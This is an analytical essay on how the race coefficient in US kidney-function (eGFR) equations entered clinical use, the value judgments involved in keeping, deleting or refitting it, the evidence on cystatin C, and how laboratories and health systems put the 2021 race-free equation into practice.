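# Removing a contested value judgment from a model already in wide use

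## How a value judgment enters a model and why it is hard to remove

Some statistical models that institutions use to make decisions contain a fixed number that settles a question of value, such as whose errors matter more or which group counts as the norm. A well-known example comes from American kidney medicine. Laboratories measure creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle, in a patient's blood. A formula combines the result with the patient's age and sex to estimate the glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which is how fast the kidneys filter blood. A lower eGFR means worse kidney function. For about two decades, the standard US formulas also raised the eGFR of any patient whose record gave their race as Black. The version published in 2009 raised it by 15.9 percent (Williams 2023, *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*).

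Bervell (2026), a physician, recalls in *When Bias Looks Like Precision* learning as a student that "being Black could change the answer to a math problem." A Black man whose estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) is 18 before the race adjustment has an eGFR of 20.9 after it (the unit is milliliters per minute, scaled to a standard body size). International guidelines recommend putting patients on the transplant waiting list, ahead of any dialysis, at 20 or below, so with the adjustment he has to wait until his kidneys get worse. Zelnick and colleagues, who studied Black patients with chronic kidney disease in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, calculated that the median time to an eGFR below 20 was 1.9 years shorter without the adjustment.

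The multiplier in this example is a coefficient, a fixed number in a formula that sets how much one input changes the result. A coefficient applied according to a person's recorded race is a race term, and so is a separate equation for each race. The 20 is a threshold, a cut-off at which a model's output triggers a decision. Putting the man on the list is a downstream decision, one that a person, an institution or another model makes using the output.

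Researchers can check the estimate by injecting a marker substance and tracking how fast it leaves the body. This gives measured GFR, the standard for judging eGFR. A model's statistical bias for a group is the typical gap between estimated and measured GFR in that group. The term doesn't refer to prejudice, and a formula with no statistical bias in any group can still strike people as unjust.

Even this technical quantity depends on how the analyst groups people. Zelnick and colleagues found that the race term made estimates too high for Black patients whose measured function was poor. A published reply, *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates and the CKD-EPI Equation*, objected to grouping patients by measured GFR. By its definition, a formula is unbiased if the people who share an estimate have measured values that average out to that estimate. Such a formula will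 still look wrong at the extremes when patients are grouped by measurement, because every estimate is noisy and people selected for very low measured values tend to have estimates above them. The reply is right about the statistics, and a doctor who sees only the estimate has good reason to want a formula that is unbiased in this sense. But a patient whose kidneys are failing has reason to care how accurate the formula is for people with low measured function.

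### What the data leave open

A simple example shows where the value judgment lies. Suppose two groups are alike in age, sex and measured kidney function, but the first has more creatinine in the blood, so a formula built for the second group underestimates the first group's kidney function by 10 points. Adding a race term leaves neither group with an error. Deleting that term without changing the rest of the formula brings back the full 10-point error for the first group.

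Instead of only deleting the input, researchers can refit the formula by removing the input and estimating all the coefficients again. In this simple case, a refit by the usual method, ordinary least squares, splits the 10 points according to who is in the data. If the first group makes up a share *p* of the sample, its estimates come out 10 × (1 − *p*) too low and the second group's come out 10 × *p* too high. At a share of 30 percent the errors are 7 and 3, and at 50 percent they are 5 and 5. Changing *p* changes how the 10-point gap between the groups is divided, but not its size. Someone has to choose *p*, by recruiting participants or by weighting them. Williams complains that the refitted kidney equation came from a sample with more than twice the Black share of the US population, which moved error onto everyone else. A sample that matched the population would have moved it back onto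 Black patients, so neither choice is neutral.

Data can show that a race term reduces average error, but not whether a formula should use race, which group's error matters more, or how much harm a wrong result does and to whom. Errors in either direction can cause harm. An estimate of kidney function that is too high can delay a diagnosis, a referral or a place on the transplant list, and can lead a doctor to prescribe a dose that weak kidneys cannot clear. An estimate that is too low can label healthy people as sick and keep them from getting useful drugs.

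Philosophers call the general form of this point the argument from inductive risk. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner 1953) is the classic statement. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We ask for more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Critics answered that the scientist need only report the probability and let others decide how to act on it. Rudner replied that reporting a probability of, say, 0.9 already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9.

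Not everyone accepts that reply. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that science can set its standards of evidence from within. In their view, the fallibility of evidence does not by itself give social values a place in scientific inference, and letting them in invites wishful thinking. They also separate whether evidence supports a claim from how to act on it. Their argument may well hold for a laboratory finding, but it is a much weaker defense of a deployed coefficient. A formula that feeds a waiting list is already being used to act, and hardly anyone denies that the consequences of error matter in deciding how to act.

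The same reasoning applies to machine learning. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) holds that how much each type of error should matter in a trained system is an ethical, political and social judgment more than a question of accuracy. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adds that designers must make trade-offs, for instance between clean data and representative data. Choosing what to predict can also involve a value judgment. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* describes a US algorithm for finding patients who needed extra services. The algorithm treated past use of health care as a sign of illness and so, even without a race term, underestimated the needs of Black patients.

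A single number can combine a factual estimate with a value judgment on subjects other than race. The economist Charles Manski gives the discount rate in climate models as an example in *What is the general Welfare?* (2025). The rate sets how much a future loss counts today. It depends partly on forecasts of the economy and partly on a view of what people now alive owe to later generations. Nicholas Stern used a low rate and concluded that the world should cut emissions fast, while William Nordhaus used a high rate and concluded that it should cut them slowly.

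Manski also explains that better data will not settle such disputes, because different kinds of equal treatment are often logically incompatible. He cites work by Jeff Dominitz on police searches for drugs: where crime rates differ between groups, no search policy can equalize both the share of innocent people detained and the share of guilty people caught. Similarly, as long as creatinine runs higher in one group at the same kidney function, a kidney formula based on creatinine has to treat people unequally in one of two ways. With a race term, it gives different results to people of different races who have the same creatinine, age and sex, while without one it gives different results, on average, to people of different races who have the same measured kidney function.

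### The view that removal is the value judgment

In Williams's account, the race coefficient was an empirical finding, and the moral choice was to remove it. He argues that researchers included race because it improved the prediction of measured GFR, not because they started from a theory about Black bodies. He considers it irrelevant that race is a social category, since regression does not require an input to be biological. He thinks patients with equal kidney function should be treated equally. A rule that instead treats patients with equal creatinine equally would have doctors diagnose Black patients at better kidney function than everyone else. He adds that the task force that recommended the new formula ruled out race before it compared the candidate formulas.

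Manski (2021) makes the more general argument in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*. A doctor can assess a patient's risk from the facts doctors routinely use, or from those facts plus one more, such as race. Leaving out the extra fact can never raise patients' average well-being, and lowers it whenever that fact would have changed the best treatment. Suppose treatment does more good than harm above a risk of 10 percent, and two racial groups of equal size face risks of 6 and 16 percent. A doctor who ignores race sees a risk of 11 percent and treats everyone, including the half for whom treatment is a mistake. If the risks were 4 and 14 percent, the same doctor would see 9 percent and treat nobody, including the half who should be treated. Manski therefore concludes that race-free prediction would harm patients of all races, and puts the burden of proof on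 those who want it.

The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the predictions are accurate, that doctors choose the best care for each patient, and that one patient's care does not affect another's. A transplant list violates the third assumption, because a kidney given to one patient is not available to another. A fixed threshold fits the second assumption poorly, because an official cut-off of 20 applies to everyone and was never the best choice for each patient.

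The case against race terms rests on more than prediction. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) warned that many race-adjusted tools could direct attention and resources toward white patients, and they wanted a plausible causal reason before anyone used a racial difference to correct a score. Manski answers that prediction requires only association. That is true for a single prediction, but it doesn't address the worry that once a formula treats a difference caused by poverty or poor care as normal, people have a reason to leave that difference alone.

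Supporters of the change recognized that it could do harm. The nephrologist Chi-yuan Hsu told Undark, for *Can an Equation to Help Determine Kidney Health Be Racist?*, that he personally wanted race out of the equation but expected both benefits and harms. He said the term had made estimates more accurate for African Americans in particular. *The new GFR equations* (2023), a commentary in a Cleveland Clinic journal, describes the motive as reducing racial inequities but asks whether the change might have unintended consequences for Black patients. Keeping the term and dropping it are therefore both value judgments. Researchers can measure how much accuracy is lost by dropping it, but Manski concedes that nobody knows how much accuracy patients would give up to reduce racial disparities.

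### Why removal gets harder with use

A coefficient is easy to change before its formula is published. It is harder to change after twenty years of use, because other people have built on the formula's output, often without knowing the coefficient exists. Health systems and insurers put algorithms into electronic records, clinical guidelines and decision tools, each with its own owner and update schedule.

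Thresholds are the most obvious obstacle. Kidney guidelines call for a work-up below an eGFR of 60, referral to a specialist below 30 and wait-listing for a transplant at 20. If a laboratory changes the formula and the guideline committees keep those cut-offs, people will cross them in both directions overnight with no change in their kidney function. If the committees move the cut-offs to compensate, they may cancel the correction. The same problem arises outside the clinic, where an employer's fitness standard or a disability pay scale may refer to a percentage of "normal" that only the old formula produces, and the people who wrote the rule may have no say over the formula.

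Changing the formula also causes a less obvious problem in patients' records. Doctors follow a disease by comparing this year's result with last year's. If a laboratory switches formulas between the two, the record shows a drop or a recovery that never happened, unless someone recalculates the older entries. Software can do that if it kept the original blood results, but if it kept only the final scores, nobody can remove the old coefficient's effect exactly.

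The people who maintain a model cannot change some of the decisions that relied on it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a 49-year-old federal prisoner born with only one kidney asked a New Jersey judge for early release, arguing that his kidney problems put him in special danger. According to an account carried by the NCJA, a US criminal justice association, the prison's medical records contained instructions to adjust kidney scores for African Americans, and the adjustment put his score on the healthy side of a common threshold for chronic kidney disease. The judge denied his request, and a laboratory's later adoption of a new equation does not change that ruling.

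### Correcting forward and looking back

The prisoner's case shows the difference between two kinds of remedy. A forward correction applies only to decisions made after it, as when laboratories report eGFR by the new formula from a certain date. A look-back recalculates past results and changes the decisions or entitlements based on them. With a forward correction, the man with an eGFR of 20.9 can join the list at his next blood test. With a look-back, someone finds the old test, works out when he would have reached 20 without the race term, and backdates his place on the list to that day, as the US transplant network eventually required for Black candidates.

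A look-back requires much more of an institution. It must still have the old inputs. Someone has to decide what would have happened under the other formula, which is easy if the decision depended on a numerical cut-off and very hard if it depended on a doctor's or judge's discretion. The institution must also still be able to grant the benefit. It can restore waiting time, but it cannot give a kidney to a patient who died in the queue. When the benefit is scarce, moving one person up also moves down someone who had no part in the error.

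Corrections of this sort differ most in who had the authority to make them. The researchers who publish a formula may have no power over the laboratories that run it, and neither may control the threshold. Corrections also differ in what replaced the old term, because deletion, a refit and a new kind of measurement spread the remaining error differently. The change may reach users by order, by software update or one hospital at a time. A forward correction applies only to future decisions, while a look-back also revisits past ones. Refitting a formula or reordering a queue is likely to leave somebody worse off, but supporters of the change have little reason to ask who.

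A new formula changes scores at once, but it may not change the care patients receive. Stanford's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* describes a study of that care, which found no evidence that the new equation had changed decisions on the outcomes it examined. The study's senior author, the health policy professor Sherri Rose, accepted that race adjustment can contribute to bias but cautioned that a different equation cannot make up for the social and structural inequities behind kidney disease.

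## The race term in kidney-function equations and what replaced it

Muscles release creatinine into the blood at a fairly steady rate, and the kidneys remove it. The blood level settles when removal matches production, and the glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is then roughly the production rate divided by the concentration. Someone who loses half their kidney function therefore ends up with about twice the concentration. Laboratories can measure the concentration cheaply, but they have no figure for production, which varies considerably between people.

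About 98 percent of circulating creatinine comes from muscle, according to Williams, so athletes have more of it than sedentary people and amputees have less. Eating cooked meat raises it temporarily. The kidneys also secrete some creatinine through their tubules, separately from filtration. The antibiotic trimethoprim interferes with that secretion, so a patient who takes it can appear to have worse kidney function with no change in GFR. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) describes these and other weaknesses and explains that doctors accept them because measuring GFR directly requires an infusion and carefully timed blood and urine samples, which is laborious and expensive.

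An eGFR formula estimates creatinine production from facts already in the patient's record. It uses age and sex because muscle, which produces creatinine, shrinks as people get older, and women on average have less of it. Race was added as a third proxy for production.

### How the race term arose

The formula that Cockcroft and Gault published in 1976, from data on 249 men, had no race term. It did have a multiplier of 0.85 for women, which they based on earlier work.

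A national health survey that ran from 1988 to 1994 then showed higher average creatinine in Black adults than in White adults. The difference could have reflected worse kidney function or higher creatinine production, and telling the two apart required measuring GFR. The Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) trial, which tested low-protein diets and strict blood pressure control in people with kidney disease, had measured it. Its researchers started from 16 candidate variables, fitted a formula to 1,070 of the patients and tested it on another 558. Among patients with the same creatinine, age and sex, those recorded as Black had a higher measured GFR, and race stayed in the formula published in 1999.

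That first version needed six inputs and multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.18. Laboratories took up a shorter version with a larger multiplier. In its final form, after chemists had standardized the creatinine test, it reads:

eGFR = 175 × creatinine^−1.154 × age^−0.203 × 0.742 (if female) × 1.212 (if Black)

Mohottige and colleagues criticize how researchers derived the race multiplier. Study staff assigned race by looking at skin color, and the analysts counted 87 Hispanic patients, 17 Asian patients and 23 others as White. To support the race term, the researchers said that Black people have more muscle on average, citing studies that used convenience samples. As Williams insists, though, the multiplier came from the regression, not from that theory. Many doctors saw the term as progress at the time because it came from research that finally included Black patients, who face a high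 risk of kidney failure.

In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a better formula, fitted to 8,254 people from ten studies, with a race multiplier of 1.159. Many of the Black participants came from a single trial of kidney disease caused by high blood pressure. Mohottige and colleagues point out that this trial had no patients with diabetes, a leading cause of kidney disease, and that nearly half its participants had incomes under $15,000 a year. They also report that the multiplier made estimates far too high in several African countries and among people of African descent in Europe. Williams explains this by saying that people in those places have less muscle than Black Americans. That may justify using the multiplier in the United States, but it also means that race was standing in for something else, which varies among people who share a racial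 label.

### The campaign and the task force

When the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology announced the replacement formula in *National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology Release New Way* (2021), they credited medical students, residents and other trainees with leading the call for it. Williams later searched the medical literature and found fifty articles that argued for abolishing the race term and none that rebutted their arguments point by point. The US House Ways and Means Committee also took an interest.

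Some hospitals acted on their own. The quickest fix was to delete the race multiplier, but Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, noted that nobody had tested this against measured GFR. Because hospitals acted separately, a Black patient's estimated kidney function could also depend on which hospital did the blood test.

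The two organizations announced a joint task force on July 2, 2020. *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases*, the task force's interim report by Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, describes how the group worked. Its 14 members included patients, kidney specialists, a pharmacist and a laboratory scientist. They declared their leanings at the first meeting, agreed to keep the discussions confidential and off social media, and met weekly by video. In January 2021 they held open forums for trainees, for professionals, and for patients and families.

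Some of the people the task force heard from believed that the race term delayed diagnosis and transplant referral for Black patients, while others believed that it captured something real and that dropping it would create new disparities. In the interim report, Delgado and colleagues wrote that nobody had conclusively traced existing disparities to the race term. They also wrote that good evidence on outcomes would probably take years, and the task force decided without waiting for it.

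Over ten months the members listed 26 ways of estimating GFR, some with race and some without, and narrowed them to five by consensus. They compared the five on six attributes, which *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, sets out:

- availability and standardization of the laboratory test
- ease of implementation
- diversity of the people used to develop the equation
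- performance against measured GFR
- consequences for care, research and the tracking of disease
- patient-centeredness

Only one of the six attributes concerns accuracy. The members published no formula for weighing them against each other, so the ranking was itself a judgment.

The final report, released on September 23, 2021, made three recommendations. All US laboratories should immediately adopt the CKD-EPI creatinine equation refitted without race. The country should use cystatin C, a second blood marker, much more widely, especially to confirm results in people who have kidney disease or are at risk of it. Funders should pay for research on new markers and on ways to end racial disparities.

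The timing partly supports Williams's complaint that the task force had ruled out race in advance. The list of 26 included formulas with race, but in March 2021, six months before the final report, the two parent organizations had already called for equations that do not use it. That left only a choice among race-free options. Four members of the task force, including Lesley Inker and the co-chair Neil Powe, were also among the researchers who produced the refitted equation. Such overlap is hard to avoid because so few people build these formulas, and the researchers disclosed it.

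### One patient under each formula

Both CKD-EPI formulas have the same shape. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, they are:

2009: eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 (if Black)

2021: eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

For women, the dividing point is 0.7 instead of 0.9, and the 2009 formula also multiplies the result by 1.018, the 2021 formula by 1.012. Both formulas use smaller exponents below the dividing point because low creatinine is less informative about the kidneys.

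For a 60-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 3.5, both the 2009 and 2021 formulas divide creatinine by 0.9, which gives 3.89. In the 2009 formula, 3.89 to the power −1.209 is 0.1936, and 0.993 to the power 60 is 0.656. Multiplying these by 141 gives an eGFR of 17.9, which the race term raises to 20.8. Inker and colleagues print the 2009 age factor with one more digit, 0.9929, which changes these results to 17.8 and 20.6. In the 2021 formula, the two factors are 0.1960 and 0.6886, and multiplying them by 142 gives 19.2. Under the older MDRD formula, which most US laboratories were still using in 2020, his eGFR is 21.8.

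Against the transplant threshold of 20, he has to wait with the race term and qualifies without it, by either method.

For a non-Black man with the same blood results, eGFR rises from 17.9 to 19.2. He still qualifies, but he is closer to the cutoff, and some slightly healthier non-Black men will no longer qualify. Under the 2009 formula, a 60-year-old man reached the cutoff, an eGFR of 20, at a creatinine of about 3.6 if he was Black and about 3.2 if he was not. Under the 2021 formula, both reach it at about 3.4, so Black men can join the list earlier than before and non-Black men have to join later.

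### Keep, delete or refit

Inker and colleagues reused the data from the 8,254 people behind the 2009 equation, 31.5 percent of whom were Black, and ran the same regression without race. They then tested the results on 4,050 different people from 12 studies, 579 of whom were Black. The table shows each equation's typical error in that second group, in the usual eGFR units, and the share of its estimates that fell within 30 percent of measured GFR. Two of the equations use cystatin C.

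| Formula | Black participants | Non-Black participants | Gap between groups | Within 30% of measured GFR (Black / non-Black) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, race term kept | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 | 85.1% / 89.5% |
| 2009, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 | 86.4% / 89.5% |
| 2021 refit | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 | 87.2% / 86.5% |
| Cystatin C alone | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 0.8 | 84.6% / 88.9% |
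| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 | 90.5% / 90.8% |

For Black participants, the refit hardly changed the size of the typical error but reversed its direction, from 3.7 too high to 3.6 too low. Whether that is an improvement depends on which error is worse. Estimates that are too low bring care forward, so there is a reasonable case, based on harm rather than accuracy, for preferring them for a group with a long record of late referral.

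For non-Black participants there was no such exchange. Their typical error went from almost nothing to 3.9 too high.

Deleting the race term and refitting the equation without it leave the same 7.6-point gap between the groups. The refit raises everyone's estimate by about 3.5 points compared with deletion. When Inker and colleagues varied the weight of Black participants in the development data from 0 to 100 percent, the error in each group changed but the gap stayed the same. They still thought the refit might be fairer than deletion, because it averages the observed differences across all people.

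It isn't certain that the old formula overestimated Black patients' kidney function. The 2009 equation was statistically unbiased for both groups in the data used to develop it. In the test data, its estimates looked too high for Black participants, but when Inker and colleagues adjusted for differences in how the studies had measured GFR, the estimates became unbiased for Black participants and too low for the others. The 3.2-point gap between the groups remained. A weakness that matters more for transplants is that only 14 of the 579 Black participants in the test data had a measured GFR below 30, so the study provides a lot of evidence about mild kidney disease but very little about Black patients near the threshold of 20.

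A much larger test came from the Mayo Clinic, where researchers had measured GFR in 33,889 patients. The 2009 formula's estimates were 1.3 points too low for Black patients and 3.1 too low for non-Black patients. The refit's estimates were 6.1 too low for Black patients and almost exact for the others. In this sample, Black patients were the group for whom accuracy declined, the reverse of what Inker and colleagues had found. In both samples, the gap between the two groups' errors was wider without the race term. At Mayo it was about 2 points with the term and just under 6 without it, whether the term was deleted or the formula was refitted.

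The Mayo researchers also looked at patients whose measured GFR was below 20. Among these, the refit moved a net 6.4 percent of Black patients to the correct side of the line and a net 5.1 percent of non-Black patients to the wrong side. A formula can thus become less accurate for a group on average and still identify more of its sickest members, because lowering every estimate in the group puts more people with failing kidneys below the line. But the figure for Black patients is imprecise, with a confidence interval from just above zero to 12.4 percent. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, by Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024; a different Williams from the critic of the refit), lists only 852 Black patients among the Mayo study's 33,889.

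### What cystatin C adds

A different marker can narrow the gap between the groups. Cystatin C is a small protein that cells throughout the body produce, so its level depends much less on muscle. The formula for it has never had a race term.

The most thorough comparison of the two markers appeared on the same day as the task force's final report. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied 1,248 American adults with chronic kidney disease, 458 of them Black. They had each participant's measured GFR, both blood markers, genetic data and several measures of body composition. The lead author, Chi-yuan Hsu, wanted race removed from the equation.

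The team tried three ways to remove race from the equation. The first was to replace it with a person's percentage of African genetic ancestry. This worked only as well as race and would require genotyping everybody. The second was to find out what race was standing in for and measure that instead. At the same creatinine, age and sex, Black participants had a measured GFR 12.8 percent higher than other participants. Accounting for height, lean mass, an electrical measure of body composition and the amount of creatinine in a day's urine reduced the difference only to 8.7 percent, leaving most of it unexplained.

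The third way was to use cystatin C. At the same measured GFR, levels in Black and non-Black participants differed by only 0.03 percent. A formula with cystatin C, age and sex underestimated GFR by about 0.3 points in both groups. A creatinine formula fitted to the same data without race underestimated it by 4.0 points for Black participants and overestimated it by 0.9 points for non-Black participants. Hsu and colleagues concluded that their data did not support removing race from creatinine formulas, and that doctors could avoid the problem by measuring cystatin C.

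Inker and colleagues reached a similar result by combining creatinine and cystatin C in a race-free formula. The gap falls from 7.6 points to 3.0, and about 90 percent of estimates in each group come within 30 percent of measured GFR. Cystatin C alone nearly closes the gap, but individual estimates scatter more widely around the true value. Yan and colleagues, who pooled 12 studies, also found very little bias in either group with cystatin C alone. With creatinine, individual results for Black participants ranged from 9.0 points too high to 12.3 too low. Some of that spread comes from mixing formulas with and without race terms, but it also reflects how much creatinine estimates depend on the sample.

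Cost and limited availability were the main reasons the task force did not make cystatin C the standard test. Few laboratories ran it routinely in 2021, and a recommendation that most of them could not follow would have left the old formula, or a mix of local fixes, in place. NIDDK, the federal institute that funds kidney research, now advises in *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy* that doctors use both creatinine and cystatin C when possible, especially when a result falls near a cut-off, as it did for the man with an eGFR of 19.2.

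### Who would be reclassified

Diao, Wu and colleagues (2022) estimated the refit's nationwide effects. They applied the old and new formulas to data from 44,360 participants in national health surveys, compared the results with the cut-offs in clinical guidelines, and scaled the numbers up to the adult population.

| Projected change | Black adults | Non-Black adults |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of chronic kidney disease | 434,000 gain one | 5.51 million lose one |
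| Stage of disease | 584,000 move to a more advanced stage | 4.59 million move to a less advanced stage |
| Eligibility to donate a kidney | 246,000 lose it | 3.96 million gain it |
| Referral to a specialist | 41,800 gain one | 75,800 lose one |
| Drug doses | 222,000 need a lower dose | 1.47 million no longer need a lower dose |

Williams emphasizes the first row, in which more than twelve people lose a diagnosis for each one who gains it. The ratio is that high mostly because the United States has nearly seven times as many non-Black adults as Black adults. As a share of each group, the two changes are similar. Inker and colleagues projected that the share of Black adults with chronic kidney disease would rise from 14.3 to 16.3 percent, and that the share of other adults with the disease would fall from 11.7 to 10.3 percent.

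"Losing a diagnosis" also overstates what happens to most of these people. The two kidney organizations estimate that about 90 percent of Americans with chronic kidney disease do not know they have it, so most of the 5.51 million had no diagnosis on record to lose. The projection also counts anyone with a single abnormal result, whereas doctors are supposed to diagnose the disease only if the abnormality persists for three months. Most of the people whose classification changes have an eGFR near 60, where disease is mild and the consequence is often monitoring. Far fewer people are affected in the referral row, which covers sicker patients.

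Specialists worry more about the row on drug doses. If the old estimates for non-Black patients were about right, 1.47 million people could now receive full doses of drugs that their kidneys clear too slowly. The change in the donation row works against the purpose of the reform, because relatives who hoped to give a kidney to a Black patient may no longer qualify.

All of these counts depend on the mix of people in the development data, as Diao and colleagues stress. In Williams's account, they defended the mix on the grounds that Black adults make up about 37 percent of Americans with kidney failure, close to their share of the sample. Williams would instead weight by share of the population, about 13 percent, which counts every adult equally rather than giving more weight to the people most affected by the disease. In countries with few Black patients, the refit mostly adds error, which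 is one reason European kidney specialists declined to adopt it.

### What the two sides disagree about

Some of the dispute is factual, and Williams is right about several of the facts. Black Americans have higher creatinine on average at the same measured GFR. The MDRD trial, the CKD-EPI data and the patients whom Hsu and colleagues studied all show this, with differences in GFR at the same creatinine of about 21, 16 and 13 percent. Critics were therefore wrong to call the race term arbitrary or debunked, as they often did. But the three figures vary too much to support a coefficient as precise as 1.159.

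The cause of the creatinine difference is still unsettled. Williams points to a French study that measured back muscle with CT scans and found that muscle explained almost all the difference between Black and White participants. He thinks Hsu and colleagues missed this because their electrical measure of muscle was too crude. He may be right, but he acknowledges that the French sample was modest. If muscle is the cause, the natural response is to measure it or use a marker that muscle doesn't affect.

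He also responds to the objection that racial categories are too vague to put in a formula. In US medical records, he notes, the recorded race of Black patients matches what they report about themselves in well over 90 percent of cases, and only 1.8 percent of the population identifies as Black together with another race. This is a fair answer about averages, but it does little for a patient with one Black parent and a creatinine of 3.5, whose eGFR under the 2009 formula was 20.8 if recorded as Black and 17.9 if not.

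Williams prefers a separate equation for each race, arguing that this would give the least biased estimates for both groups, which is probably true of creatinine formulas. The task force rejected race for other reasons, mainly that it is a social category and hides the diversity within each group. Williams is right about what a regression can use, but the underlying objection is that a laboratory should not sort patients by race to decide how sick they are, even when sorting improves the average estimate. The numbers in the tables above do not settle whether that view is right.

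Williams infers from patient outcomes that the people the new formula added to the diagnosed group were not really ill, but the outcomes don't establish this. He cites records of US veterans with an eGFR below 60. With the old formula, 15.2 of every 1,000 Black veterans in this group went on to dialysis or a transplant each year. The new formula put more Black veterans in the group, and the rate fell to 10.5. But people just below the cut-off are healthier on average than those further below it, so the rate would have fallen even if every added diagnosis had been right.

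Williams also cites data from Gutiérrez and colleagues, in which Black people with an eGFR of 60 under the old formula were 2.8 times as likely to reach kidney failure as others with the same eGFR. Under the new formula the ratio was 1.3, which could be due to chance. Williams counts this against the refit, arguing that a formula that hides a real difference in risk must be misclassifying some patients. It could equally count in the refit's favor, because the same eGFR now indicates nearly the same risk for Black patients as for others. Part of the extra risk comes from variants of the *APOL1* gene that are common in people of recent African ancestry, and GFR does not capture that part.

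Williams's argument rests on the principle that patients with equal measured GFR should get equal treatment. But doctors care about GFR largely because it helps predict what will happen to a patient. If one of two patients with equal GFR is far more likely to develop kidney failure, it is not obvious that the same threshold should apply to both. Someone who wants care to follow risk has a reason to see Black patients earlier. Giving them a lower eGFR does this, but only crudely, because it applies equally to those with and without the gene variants.

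## How laboratories and health systems switched equations

In September 2021 the kidney task force asked every American laboratory to adopt the refitted equation immediately, but it had no power to require this. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, had surveyed 6,200 of them in 2019 and found that 43 percent used the MDRD formula, 34 percent used the 2009 CKD-EPI formula and 23 percent used formulas that did not suit the current creatinine test. *National Kidney Foundation Laboratory Engagement Working Group Recommendations for Implementing the CKD-EPI* (Miller, Kaufman and colleagues, 2022) cites this survey and takes "immediately" to mean as promptly as each laboratory could manage.

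### From the formula to the patient's report

Updating the calculation was the easy part of the switch, because a laboratory already using the 2009 formula only had to replace its coefficients. Programmers then had to test the results around a creatinine of 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. The exponent changes at those values, so a mistake there would affect some patients and not others.

Merging the two eGFR results into one took more coordination. Most laboratories had been printing both on every adult's report, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. Labcorp's *Assessment of a new race-free CKD-EPI 2021cr equation* mentions that the company, which runs laboratories across the country, did not record race on its order form. Whoever read a report with two values therefore had to decide which one applied.

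Electronic systems identify each result by a code, so the new single result needed its own. Labcorp (2022) told customers in a guide that its result code 100779 would replace 100791 and 100797, and that offices receiving results electronically would have to update their own systems. The new result also needed an entry in LOINC, a shared coding system that lets hospitals and researchers recognize a test whichever laboratory ran it. The committee in charge issued the LOINC codes within days instead of the usual six months or more (Charles, Lewis and colleagues, 2024, *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*).

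A separate code also helps keep old and new values off the same trend line, where a change of equation can look like a change in the patient's kidneys. In Miller and colleagues' table of old and new values, a 50-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 1.5 goes from 62 under the 2009 formula to 56 under the new one. That is below 60, the cut-off for chronic kidney disease, so on a chart he seems to have developed the disease. If a laboratory had been using the MDRD formula, a 50-year-old woman who is not Black and has a creatinine of 1.0 goes from 59 to 69 and seems to have recovered.

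Miller and colleagues advised laboratories to warn doctors, pharmacists, dietitians and transplant services before the change, and to reassure patients that their true kidney function had not changed. They discouraged laboratories from temporarily printing the old and new values side by side. Doing so would have given doctors a new baseline, but Miller and colleagues thought that several numbers might confuse people and would prolong the use of race. Labcorp told doctors that nobody needed a new blood test, since the creatinine result was still valid, and pointed them to an online calculator for converting old eGFRs, which left each doctor to decide whether to recalculate a patient's history.

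Some notices announced other changes at the same time. Cleveland Clinic Laboratories' *Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR) Updates* announced that on February 26, 2022, the laboratory would replace the MDRD formula and raise the highest value it reported from 60 to 150. Patients with healthy kidneys, whose earlier reports had shown only that their eGFR was above 60, could now see it change from year to year. Life insurers also use eGFR to assess applicants, and ExamOne's *Kidney function equation (eGFR) transition for life insurance testing panels* told them that their test panels would change.

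### Who could order the change

The Veterans Administration (VA) could order the switch in its own laboratories. *A Step Toward Health Equity for Veterans* notes that the VA had been using the MDRD formula. Its kidney program set April 1, 2022, as the date for all VA laboratories to change, and most reported doing so, according to Robeznieks in *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care*. The transplant network had authority over transplant hospitals, and later in 2022 it barred them from using race-based formulas. Neither had authority over the laboratories that served ordinary clinics.

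The College of American Pathologists came closest to having the power to require a switch, because it inspects laboratories. Its *CAP Recommendations to Aid in Adoption of New eGFR Equation* urged laboratories to switch "as quickly as feasible" but noted that the college's accreditation program did not require any particular eGFR formula. The program did require laboratories to review their calculations every two years and after any system change that might affect them, so it added work for laboratories that switched.

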